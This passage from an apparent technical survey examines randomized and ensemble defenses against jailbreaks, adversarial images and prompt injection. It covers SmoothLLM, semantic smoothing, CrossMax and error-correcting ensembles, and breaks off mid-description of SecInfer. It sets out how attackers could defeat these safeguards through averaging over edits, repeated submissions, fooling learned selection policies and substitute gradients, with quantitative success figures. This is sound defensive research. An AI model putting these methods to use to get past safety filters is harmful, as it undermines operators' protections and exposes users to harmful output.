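| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
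|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but PAIR still worked on about half of the requests against Vicuna. A simple filter for improbable text did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG. PAIR's average success rate was 36% against the filter and 21% against SmoothLLM.

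In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) retested SmoothLLM on Vicuna as a baseline for a rival defense. With ten copies and 10% swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 94% to 7%, but PAIR's fell only from 84.1% to 65.8%. SmoothLLM also made ordinary answers much worse. Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM compares the model's answers with reference answers, fell from 61.5 to 27.8. Robey and colleagues measured a smaller loss with gentler settings (20 copies and 5% patches), as Vicuna's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

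They also describe a variant meant to avoid this loss. It raises γ to (N − 1)/N, so the vote is "jailbroken" only if every copy is jailbroken. Otherwise, the system returns the model's response to the original prompt. Taken literally, this rule would pass nearly every GCG prompt to the unprotected model, yet the reported success rates for GCG are at most 2%. The description probably contains a mistake, and anyone building the variant should check which way the threshold works.

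### How a vote can help the attacker

Let p be the probability that one randomly altered copy of a given prompt produces a jailbreak. The system alters each copy independently, so the number of jailbroken responses follows a binomial distribution. With N = 10, the attacker needs at least six, and succeeds with probability

s = Σ C(10, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(10 − j), summed over j from 6 to 10

With N = 2, the attacker needs both copies, so s = p². The two rules give these results:

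| Chance per copy (p) | Success with two copies | Success with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

If p is the attacker's chance of success against a single copy, a vote of ten lowers that chance when p is below about 0.58 and raises it when p is above. Adding copies makes the change around the threshold sharper. A vote of two never helps the attacker, because p² is always smaller than p. Against a prompt with p = 0.8, two copies protect the model better than ten do and use a fifth of the compute.

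*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports a possible real case of this. Adding SmoothLLM to Llama 3 8B raised the success rate of the paper's attack from 86% to 95%. A vote would produce such a rise if most of the prompts kept working after the edits, but a judge that misclassifies confused replies as jailbreaks could also produce it.

The vote makes fragile prompts fail more consistently and sturdy ones succeed more consistently, so an average success rate can hide large differences between prompts. When PAIR's success rate against Vicuna falls from 82% to 47%, the 47% is an average across prompts. Some of them probably work nearly every time, and an attacker can find out which.

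### Rewriting prompts instead of misspelling them

Typos damage harmless requests but leave the argument of a well-written jailbreak intact. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) replaces typos with rewriting. The LLM itself rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating it into French, summarizing it, paraphrasing it, or laying it out as a formatted document. The judging and voting work as in SmoothLLM.

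One version picks the rewriting at random. Another uses a small neural network, called a policy, to choose one for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained the policy by rewarding it when the LLM refused known attacks or correctly answered harmless prompts.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. The system changes random characters or words in each of N = 10 copies of the prompt, then applies one of the seven rewritings to repair the text. If more than half of the responses comply, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

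They compared the three defenses on Vicuna with 7 billion parameters, using attacks optimized against the unprotected model. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. The last column is the share of harmless instructions that the model followed correctly:

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
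| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic Smoothing, random choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 25.2% |
| Semantic Smoothing, policy | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The policy accounts for most of the improvement. It cut PAIR's success rate against Semantic Smoothing from 42% to 22%, and adding a first step of random changes lowered it only to 20%. On GPT-3.5, the full method reduced PAIR's success rate from 56% to 12% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 64% to 31%.

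The preprint of the Semantic Smoothing paper (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the learned policy mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. The policy therefore works as an attack detector, and attackers have a reason to fool it because the light edits protect much less. In the published tests, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 56.7% of the time when the defense only corrected spelling, compared with 26.7% when it summarized. An attacker who made a jailbreak look harmless to the policy could expect the weaker treatment. Since the policy is an ordinary neural network, someone with its parameters could compute gradients through it. Neither team tested an attack aimed at the policy.

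Rewriting is also slow. On one GPU, Ji and colleagues measured an average of 0.7 seconds per prompt for unprotected Vicuna, about 8 seconds for SmoothLLM and 51 seconds for Semantic Smoothing with the policy. Running the copies in parallel on four GPUs cut the Semantic Smoothing time to 3.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues suggest using fewer copies to save time. Against GCG on Llama 2, the attack success rate was 0.5% to 1.0% with two copies and at most 0.8% with ten. They take this as a sign that the number of copies matters little, but the two-copy vote also has a stricter rule, because both responses must comply.

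### Averaging over edits

In vision, EOT looks for an image that works on average over the defense's random choices. The equivalent for text is to raise p:

maximize Pr[JB(LLM(Q)) = 1] over prompts P, where Q is a randomly altered copy of P

Let p be the probability that a randomly altered copy of the prompt jailbreaks the model. The attacker can focus on raising p and ignore the vote, because a higher p also raises the chance of winning the vote. They can estimate p by running the model on M altered copies and taking the fraction that succeed. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/M). For p = 0.5, that is 0.16 with ten copies and 0.05 with 100.

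Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defense, SmoothLLM, by averaging GCG's loss over altered copies of the prompt. This failed because changing characters changes how the text divides into tokens, so the copies had different lengths and GCG couldn't combine their differently shaped gradients. They then built a surrogate that changes random tokens instead of characters, and only in the attack string. Strings optimized against the surrogate worked no better than ordinary GCG strings on the real SmoothLLM with N = 10.

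Robey and colleagues also argue that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM adaptively, because SmoothLLM has no gradient. Vision researchers had relied on the same argument until BPDA provided approximate gradients. The surrogate test has much the same problem as the original test of BaRT, where a poor stand-in made a weak defense look strong. For instance, SmoothLLM also alters the request, which the surrogate leaves unchanged. The surrogate also replaced the defense throughout the search, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that attackers should use a stand-in only to compute gradients.

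GCG makes this separation easy because it uses gradients only to propose substitutions. An attacker could take the proposals from the surrogate and score them on copies altered exactly as in SmoothLLM. The copies' different token counts wouldn't matter at that stage, because the attacker needs only a score from each copy. Random search would need no gradients.

A failed search shows only that one method with one budget found nothing, so a string that still works after random character changes could exist. Robey and colleagues report how the strings did against SmoothLLM but not against the surrogate, so readers can't tell whether the search was too weak to beat even the surrogate or the surrogate was too different from the real defense.

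Randomness is harder for GCG to handle than for PGD. PGD's many small steps average it out, but GCG replaces a whole token at each step and keeps the best of 512 candidates. With one random draw per candidate, GCG would tend to keep a string that scored well by chance over one that works reliably, so it probably needs several draws. Scoring every candidate on ten draws would raise the number of model runs in an attack from about 256,000 to 2.56 million, which is a lot of computation but still feasible. Robey and colleagues put a GCG run at roughly 90 minutes on an A100 GPU, so ten times the work would take about 15 hours, and the attacker could reuse the result.

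The defender must run the model N times for each query an attacker sends. But an attacker who can only send queries gets little feedback. Even a large improvement, such as raising a prompt's single-run success rate p from 0.05 to 0.2, is hard to detect, because the prompt still gets past a vote of ten less than 1% of the time. The attacker could get around this by practicing on a similar open model, if the prompts transfer.

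### Fluent prompts don't need averaging

A PAIR prompt might ask for instructions as part of a story. It works because of its meaning, which a few typos don't change, so it may have a high p even though nobody optimized it to withstand random edits.

The best evidence for this comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared six kinds of random edit, with ten copies and q = 10%:

| Edit | GCG success | PAIR success |
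|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% |
| Insert characters | 6% | 78% |
| Swap characters | 3% | 72% |
| Patch of characters | 10% | 78% |
| Insert words | 23% | 60% |
| Delete words | 26% | 60% |
| Substitute words | 17% | 50% |

Character edits were best against GCG and worst against PAIR. Word edits were more effective against PAIR, presumably because they change the meaning more, but at least half of its prompts still worked.

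Other fluent attacks also lost little. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the success rate of the genetic search fell only from 74% to 65% against a similar wrapper with four copies. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (2026) approximated SmoothLLM with five copies and a majority vote. The success rate of the paper's own attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell from 87% to 80%, and that of the Crescendo attack fell from 64% to 53%. But the defense stopped more than a third of PAIR's successes, cutting its rate from 30% to 19%.

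These results probably understate what fluent prompts can do. PAIR stops at the first response its judge accepts, so some of its prompts may have worked by luck and would fail on a second try even without a defense. An attacker could keep revising until a prompt worked several times in a row, which would favor prompts with a high p.

GCG prompts can carry some meaning even when they look like gibberish. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase these prompts and showed people two paraphrases along with the model's response to one of the original prompts. People picked the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the strings amounted to requests for a particular format or programming language. If a string can work through its meaning, a search may find strings that still work after edits, though nobody has shown this for SmoothLLM.

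### Tests against attackers who adapt

Semantic Smoothing was tested against more adaptive attacks than SmoothLLM was in its original paper. Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and PromptRS, a random search over prompts, directly against the defended models. On Vicuna, the policy version let through 22.0% of PAIR attacks prepared against the unprotected model and 36.0% when PAIR could respond to the defense. Their preprint has a similar result for AutoDAN, a genetic search that refines handwritten jailbreaks, with 26% for prepared attacks and 42% for adaptive ones.

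In some of the other results, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than prepared ones. With PromptRS on Vicuna, prepared attacks beat the swap version of SmoothLLM 57.3% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so only 37.3% of the time. As with the image ensembles, a lower rate for the adaptive attack means that the search was too weak. The two kinds of test also had very different baselines. On Llama 2 without any defense, PAIR's success rate was 83.3% in the prepared test and 19.3% in the adaptive test. The adaptive results are therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

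For Disrupt-and-Rectify, Lin and colleagues ran only PAIR adaptively. Its success rate against the policy version rose from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5, while against SmoothLLM on Vicuna it rose from 52% to 60%. They explain that only attacks without gradients can adapt to these defenses. But they also ran AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-3.5, a closed model, so that attack evidently doesn't need gradients either. Leaving it out of the adaptive tests is odd, because it was more successful than PAIR on three of the four models.

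### Trying again

All of these rates count one submission per prompt, but an attacker can submit a prompt again. If each try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 0.05 and k = 50, this is 0.92. Repeating a prompt is worthwhile against a random defense because each submission gets a new draw. A fully deterministic system would give the same answer each time. A defender could fix the random choices for each prompt, but an attacker could get a different set by adding a space.

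Voting slows this attacker down if p is low. With p = 0.2 and a single altered copy, the attacker needs 11 tries for a more than 90% chance of success. With a vote of ten, the attacker needs about 360 tries for the same chance. The benefit shrinks quickly as p rises. Against the same vote of ten, 13 tries are enough at p = 0.4, and at p = 0.8 the first try succeeds 97% of the time.

Best-of-N jailbreaking (Hughes and colleagues), which is unrelated to best-of-N sampling, attacks a model using only random edits to the prompt. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as making 10,000 altered versions of a harmful request, without optimizing any of them, and checking one response to each. SmoothLLM uses random edits as a defense because they usually disrupt an attack. But random edits can also occasionally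 get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, and this attacker needs that to happen only once.

Beyer and colleagues studied how attackers should divide their computation between improving a prompt and collecting more responses to it. They ran five attacks on four small open models, using 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for GCG after 250 steps. The last column is the formula above applied to the success rate for one response.

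| Model | One response | At least one of 50 | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | over 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | over 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |

Repetition made attacks much more successful, but less so than the formula predicts, because the average includes some requests that almost never succeed. Circuit breakers, a defense built into the model, resisted attacks much better than the other models' training. Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 with one response but less safe with 50, so a test with a single response can rank models incorrectly.

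Extra responses also take little computation. One GCG step took as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens each. Standard attacks typically collect one response. Collecting 100 to 200 was the most efficient way to match the harm they achieved, and in some cases took only a hundredth of the computation. On Llama 3.1, plain requests with no attack string succeeded 46% of the time with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000.

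Taking the worst of many responses also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses about 39% of the time. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge designed to raise few false alarms, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also didn't test a voting defense. An attacker facing SmoothLLM has to win a majority vote on each attempt, so the numbers in the table don't directly apply to it.

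### Rate limits and bans

A service can limit how often people try, but a rate limit alone mostly delays the attacker. With s = 0.05 and ten tries a day, the attacker has a 40% chance of success on the first day and a 92% chance by the end of the fifth.

Bans can do more. Suppose that each failed try leads to a ban with probability d. The attacker then succeeds before being banned with probability

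s / (s + (1 − s)d)

For s = 0.05, the attacker's chance of success is 84% if d is 0.01, 34% if d is 0.1 and under 10% if d is 0.5. Detection and the price of a new account both matter more than the limit on tries. With d = 0.1 and five accounts, the attacker's chance rises to 88%.

A voting defense could help with detection, because it produces evidence that SmoothLLM throws away. If p = 0.4, the attack usually loses the vote, but at least one of the ten responses is a jailbreak 99.4% of the time. An operator could record these near misses and act on accounts that produce many of them. A single flagged response wouldn't be enough for a ban, because if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, almost 10% of harmless prompts will have at least one flag among their ten copies.

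None of this stops somebody who runs an open model on their own computer, since they can remove both the limits and the vote. These measures also do little against prompt injection, where every user whose assistant reads the malicious page gives the attack another try. The attacker may not have an account, so a ban would punish those users, who are the victims.

### Does the lesson from vision hold?

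EOT hasn't yet broken an LLM defense the way it broke random image defenses. Robey and colleagues tried and failed, though they used a poor surrogate, and optimizing text over random edits is harder and takes more computation than optimizing pixels. Disrupt-and-Rectify held adaptive PAIR to a 22% success rate on Vicuna, while attacks on the early image defenses usually reached 100%. But the EOT objective still describes what an attacker needs, and fluent prompts often meet it without any averaging. SmoothLLM defends well against existing GCG strings but poorly against attackers who write in ordinary language.

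The trade-off between robustness and invariance seems to carry over better to LLMs. Gao and colleagues argued that a random defense stops working as the classifier learns to ignore the randomness. A useful LLM has to ignore typos and rewording in honest requests, so it will usually ignore them in a fluent jailbreak too. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM roughly halved the share of instructions that Vicuna followed, and PAIR still succeeded 52% of the time. Models that read misspelled text better should lose less quality under SmoothLLM but will probably also gain less protection.

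GCG strings are an exception, because few honest users need a model to understand gibberish. The learned policies also strike a better balance by making bigger changes to prompts that resemble attacks. Their protection depends on recognizing attacks, which is hardest when attackers write prompts to look harmless.

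## How the combining rule hid weakness in image defenses

When an attacker searches for an image that fools several models at once, the gradient must pass back through the combining rule before it reaches the models. Some rules block almost all of it. PGD then makes little progress and the defense looks strong, even though the individual models are no harder to fool.

### How a rule can block the gradient

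Suppose three classifiers vote on a picture of a cat. As the attacker changes the pixels, the count stays at three votes for "cat" until one classifier switches to another label. The count's gradient is zero between switches, so PGD has no direction to follow, even if all three classifiers are about to switch.

Sorting rules and maxima pass a gradient back to only one or two members at a time. If the output for each class is the second-highest score that any member gives it, only the member that gave that score receives a gradient for that class. Once the attacker raises the score enough that another member takes second place, the gradient abruptly switches to that member. If the defense also adds random noise, the member receiving the gradient can change at every step.

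Even averaging probabilities can hide a gradient. A network computes raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With two classes, if one logit leads the other by m, the leading class gets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope with respect to m is p(1 − p). At a lead of 1 the slope is 0.20, but at a lead of 20 it is about two billionths. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 there, so the computed slope is exactly 0.

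Attackers usually replace the combining rule with a smoother substitute, attack that version, and test the resulting images on the real system. This resembles BPDA, except that attackers often keep the substitute for the whole search instead of using it only to compute gradients. It can work well because the networks, where the weakness lies, stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks often fail to transfer from a separately trained copy, even one with the same architecture, but can transfer well from a nearly identical model that is easier to attack.

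One substitute for a vote divides each member's raw scores by a small number τ before the softmax. Each member then gives nearly its whole vote to its leading class, but the vote still has a slope. A smaller τ brings the substitute closer to the real vote but also makes it harder to attack, because the slope shrinks. At a lead of 1, the slope is 0.20 for τ = 1 and 0.0005 for τ = 0.1.

### The same networks under different rules

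Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, measured how much the rule matters by combining the same trained networks in three ways. They attacked each version with 500 steps of PGD and with a stronger attack of their own. (For votes, they used the softened version with τ = 0.1.) The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01:

| Ensemble | Combining rule | PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, five members | Average probability | 54.6% | 39.5% |
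| DVERGE, five members | Vote | 44.3% | 34.5% |
| DVERGE, five members | Average raw score | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Gradient diversity, eight members | Average probability | 53.4% | 27.4% |
| Gradient diversity, eight members | Vote | 49.6% | 20.2% |
| Gradient diversity, eight members | Average raw score | 53.7% | 30.7% |

For DVERGE, averaging raw scores is ten points better than averaging probabilities under the stronger attack, but PGD makes averaging probabilities look like the most robust rule. With raw scores, PGD was already within a point of the best result.

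The clearest case is a three-member ADP ensemble. When Yu and colleagues reran the defense's original test, the ensemble kept 41.6% accuracy when its members voted, but only 3.4% when their raw scores were averaged. The stronger attack cut both to 0.3% or less. Voting had appeared to help almost entirely because a vote was harder for the original attack to beat.

An ensemble can be hard to attack for reasons other than its combining rule. PGD overestimated the gradient-diversity ensemble's robustness by 23 points even with raw scores. The members' gradients can partly cancel when the attacker adds them up, as with random purifications. The stronger attack gives more weight to members whose scores have more influence on the ensemble's decision, and stops targeting a member once it gives a wrong label.

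An attack can also exploit the fact that an average can be wrong while most members are right. Suppose two networks give "cat" 60% and "truck" 40%, and a third gives "truck" 99%. The average favors "truck" by about 60% to 40%. Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it averaged raw scores. Changing the result of a vote requires fooling at least half the members, yet voting was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles.

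### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed a combining rule to stop one badly fooled member from dominating the result. The full defense works like this:

1. Make four versions of the image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarge them all to the same size.
2. Add random noise to each version, shift it by a few pixels, and slightly change its contrast and color.
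3. Feed all four versions to one network together.
4. Attach a simple classifier to each of several layers of the network, so that every layer produces its own scores.
5. Combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the layers as an ensemble because attacks transferred poorly between them. When they attacked the final layer, the middle layers still mostly recognized the original object. As with DVERGE, low transfer doesn't rule out an image that fools many layers at once.

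They reported that three copies of the defense combined had 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both at ε = 8/255. The best published models had 73.7% and 42.7%, but they needed adversarial training, which this defense did not use.

### CrossMax on a small example

CrossMax borrows an idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An extreme score from one layer should likewise gain the attacker nothing. The rule has three steps:

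1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest of what remains. The class with the largest result wins.

The released code uses k = 3, and for ensembles of separate networks the rule takes the median. With three layers, the median is the second-highest value, so this example uses k = 2. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has badly fooled the late layer. Each cell shows the raw score, the result of step 1 and the result of step 2:

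| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −1 → 0 | 0 → −3 → −3 |
| Middle | 5 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −4 → −3 | 3 → −2 → −2 |
| Late | 1 → −8 → −8 | 0 → −9 → −8 | 9 → 0 → 0 |
| Output | 0 | −3 | −2 |

CrossMax picks "cat" with a lead of 2 over "truck". A plain average would have picked "truck" by 4 to 3, so the rule works as its designers intended.

But the lead depends on only two of the nine raw scores. The output for "cat" stays at 0 because two layers rank it first, and step 1 sets both scores to 0 whatever they were. The output for "truck" is the middle layer's truck score minus its cat score, 3 − 5 = −2. Raising the late layer's truck score from 9 to 90 changes nothing. Raising the early layer's truck score also changes nothing until it passes 1. The early layer then determines the truck output instead of the middle layer, and the gradient switches to it.

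The attacker only needs the middle layer to rank "truck" above "cat", because then two layers rank "truck" first and it wins. With three layers and k = 2, any class that two layers rank first wins, so CrossMax is mostly a majority vote here. Compared with averaging, it requires the attacker to fool one more layer and gives them much less help in finding out how.

### A check for gradient masking that missed it

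Some of the original results already pointed to this problem. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the same ten ordinary networks at ε = 4/255, changing only the rule that combined them. Accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction, 22% with both, and 0% with both in the reverse order. Some of the gain could be real, since the rule affects how many networks the attacker has to fool. But a rule that made the gradient less useful to the attacker would also raise the measured accuracy.

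"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" checked for gradient masking. In a version with light adversarial training, replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.8% to 39.1%. The paper took this as reassuring, expecting a masked defense to lose much more.

The test was too weak to support that conclusion. They attacked each version separately, and the version that used the average kept the noise and both subtractions, which can also disrupt gradients. A more direct test would have been to build adversarial images against the version with the average and try them on the original.

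They also argued that attacks on their model change images in ways a person can recognize. For example, pushing a picture of a pear toward "apple" splits the pear into two apples. They proposed that a model with this property will also be robust. The property did not protect the defense, although the proposal seems plausible because noise-like attacks are typical of weak models.

### How the defense fell

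The evaluation by Zhang and colleagues first appeared as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and later in a corrected version under a new title. They found that the loss was very spiky, rising and falling sharply between almost identical images, so a gradient at one point says little about the loss a short distance away. The corrected results for CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, are:

| Attack | Accuracy |
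|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Longer gradient attack | 54.0% |
| Images built against a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| Best combination | 10.9% |

Of the changes from one row to the next, replacing CrossMax with an average made the largest difference. The attack in the third row optimized images against a copy of the defense without CrossMax, and those images fooled the real defense much more often than images optimized directly against it. They transferred so well because the copy had the same network and layers as the real defense. Averaging over the random noise with EOT helped the attack by only about five points.

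On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The defense kept a little robustness on both datasets, but far less than the original tests suggested.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test on the original evaluation. The test runs an attack on a problem known to have an adversarial example, so a good attack should pass nearly every time. The original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. This kind of test is useful because it can reveal a weak attack before anyone has found a better one.

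### The attackers' own mistake

The first version of the evaluation had reported even lower accuracies, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains why they were wrong. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20, enough to obscure the picture with noise.

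Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected their results. They now make the attacked images with one script and check them with another. This is a sensible precaution for any attack, because a mistake in the first script can't affect the check.

Fort still considers the defense underrated. The evaluation used a simple demonstration version, and a stronger version that uses all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own attack. His complaint about the choice of target is fair, but he describes the 20% figure as preliminary, and a better attack could lower it. It is also far below the 46% that he and Lakshminarayanan had reported for a single copy of the defense.

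Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. Some changes within 8/255 may therefore alter what people see, at least in such tiny pictures. But two images are very little evidence. Other models also kept more than 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within the same limit, so changes in what people see can hardly explain a fall to 11%.

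### An average in place of a vote

An attacker's substitute for the combining rule doesn't always have to imitate it closely. EMPIR takes a majority vote, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it by running PGD on its members' average probabilities.

They were surprised that this worked, because the average isn't what they call a consistent objective, one where a higher value always means a stronger attack. For example, if two networks give the wrong label 51% each and the third gives the correct label 99%, the majority vote is already wrong, but the average still favors the correct label by about 66% to 34%. The average can also be wrong while the vote is still right, as in the earlier example with a 99% "truck".

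PGD pushed the networks far enough that these differences rarely mattered. EMPIR's coarsely rounded networks could also have blocked gradients, but its code already included an approximation like BPDA. The attackers planned to design a better objective only if the simple one failed, and it didn't. They suggest that an objective closer to the real vote might remove the last 1.5% of accuracy.

### Error-correcting codes

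Verma and Swami's defense combines its members with error-correcting output codes, an idea from communications engineering. Each class gets a codeword, a string of bits, and each member is trained to predict one bit. The system compares the predicted string with all the codewords and returns the class with the closest one. If any two codewords differ in at least d bits, the system can tolerate

⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

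wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 16-bit codewords that differ in at least eight places, it tolerates three wrong bits, so an attacker has to flip at least four. Each member also learns a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, which should make the members harder to fool together.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and almost 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because an attacker allowed ε = 0.5 can turn every picture a uniform gray. Accuracy should then have fallen to about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Verma and Swami instead treated the decline in accuracy at larger ε as evidence against gradient masking.

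The attack failed because of the decoding. The code squeezed each member's output into a fixed range, took a logarithm, applied the softmax and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. The squeezing function is almost flat for confident outputs, and the later steps made the gradient numerically unstable.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and replaced the loss with one based on the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five starts for each, and accepted any successful image found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

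Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, found another weakness in the design. Groups of four members shared most of their layers to save computation. In Philippon and Gagné's rebuilt 16-bit version, accuracy under an adaptive attack was 1.4% with shared layers and 26.4% with fully separate members. An ordinary ensemble of 16 networks had accuracy close to zero, so the codes may offer some protection once the members are separate. The 26.4% is an upper limit, though, and the tests don't appear to have included the repeated, targeted attacks that had cut the original's accuracy from 20% to under 5%.

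### When the substitute is the wrong target

A smoother substitute can also weaken an attack. Philippon and Gagné's ordinary ensemble of 16 networks adds up its members' probabilities, and PGD with the usual loss cut its accuracy to 0.4%. When they removed the members' softmax and added up the raw scores instead, the same attack left accuracy at 61.3% with 16 networks and 21.8% with six.

The attack probably failed because adding raw scores makes the ensemble look far too confident. If each of 16 networks prefers the correct class by 5 points, the total lead is 80, and the usual loss has almost no gradient there. The attack worked again with a loss based on the gap between the scores, which keeps its gradient at large leads. The same substitute then brought accuracy to 0.0%. An evaluator who tried only the first loss might have concluded that the ensemble was robust.

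Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that averaging can also fail for geometric reasons. They studied ensembles that pick one member at random for each input. The standard attack maximizes the members' average loss, weighted by the chance of picking each. With a fixed set of members, an attacker can compute this average exactly, so noise in the gradient isn't a problem, but the attack can still miss adversarial examples.

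For example, suppose the system picks between two classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker can move the image a distance of 1 in any direction. Moving it 0.8 to the east fools one classifier, and moving it 0.8 to the north fools the other. Either move would make the system wrong half the time. But the average gradient points northeast, and an attacker who follows it for a distance of 1 moves the image only 0.71 east and 0.71 north, which fools neither classifier.

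Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack takes the members one at a time instead. It looks for a change that fools the next member, combines it with the changes so far, and keeps the result if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They tested it on randomized ensembles of adversarially trained networks, which had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single such network. Under the new attack, the ensembles were less robust than the single network.

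The CrossMax example has the same kind of mismatch. The average already favors "truck", so a search that ends at its first success against the average would stop while the real defense still answers "cat". An attacker who kept searching and tested each new image on the real defense could still get the middle layer to switch.

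## Attacks on votes, judges and selectors in LLM defenses

The image defenses combined scores with a fixed formula. An attacker could change the scores that went into CrossMax or a vote, but not the formula itself. Many LLM defenses instead have another model read the candidate responses and pick one. An attacker who controls some of the text in those responses can try to influence the choice as well as the candidates.

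### What the attacker has to win

Combining rules differ in how much of the system an attacker must defeat. It also matters whether the attacker wants to control the answer or only to stop the user from getting a useful one:

| Rule | To control the answer | To make the task fail |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Win more than half of the samples | Spoil or split the votes |
| Largest cluster | Win the largest group of similar responses | Scatter or spoil the correct responses |
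| Reward model | Win one sample and get it the highest score | Get any useless response the highest score |
| LLM judge | Win one sample and the judge's choice | Get the judge to reject everything or pick a useless response |
| Veto by any checker | Get past every checker | Set off one checker |

A rule that picks the largest cluster of similar responses can be easier to beat than a strict majority vote. If two of five responses give the attacker's one-word answer, and the three unaffected responses are worded so differently that each forms its own cluster, the attacker wins with two samples instead of the three a majority would require.

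A reward model or judge can go wrong with only one contaminated sample, but it can also get the answer right with only one good sample. Suppose each of five samples independently does the attacker's task with probability p. The attacker's chance of success then depends heavily on the selector:

| p | Selector always finds a good sample if there is one | Majority vote | Selector always picks a contaminated sample if there is one |
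|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Replacing a vote with a judge therefore makes sense only if the judge is hard to fool. A judge that can reject every candidate could reduce the first column to zero, but the user would sometimes get no answer.

### How SecInfer chooses a response

SecInfer, by Liu and colleagues, is a selector built specifically against prompt injection. It works like this:

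1. For each of five samples, pick one of five system prompts at random. They all ask the model to reason briefly before answering, but in different words.
2. Generate a response, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
3. If the user's task has a fixed set of answers, discard any response that doesn't give exactly one of them, and take a vote among the rest.
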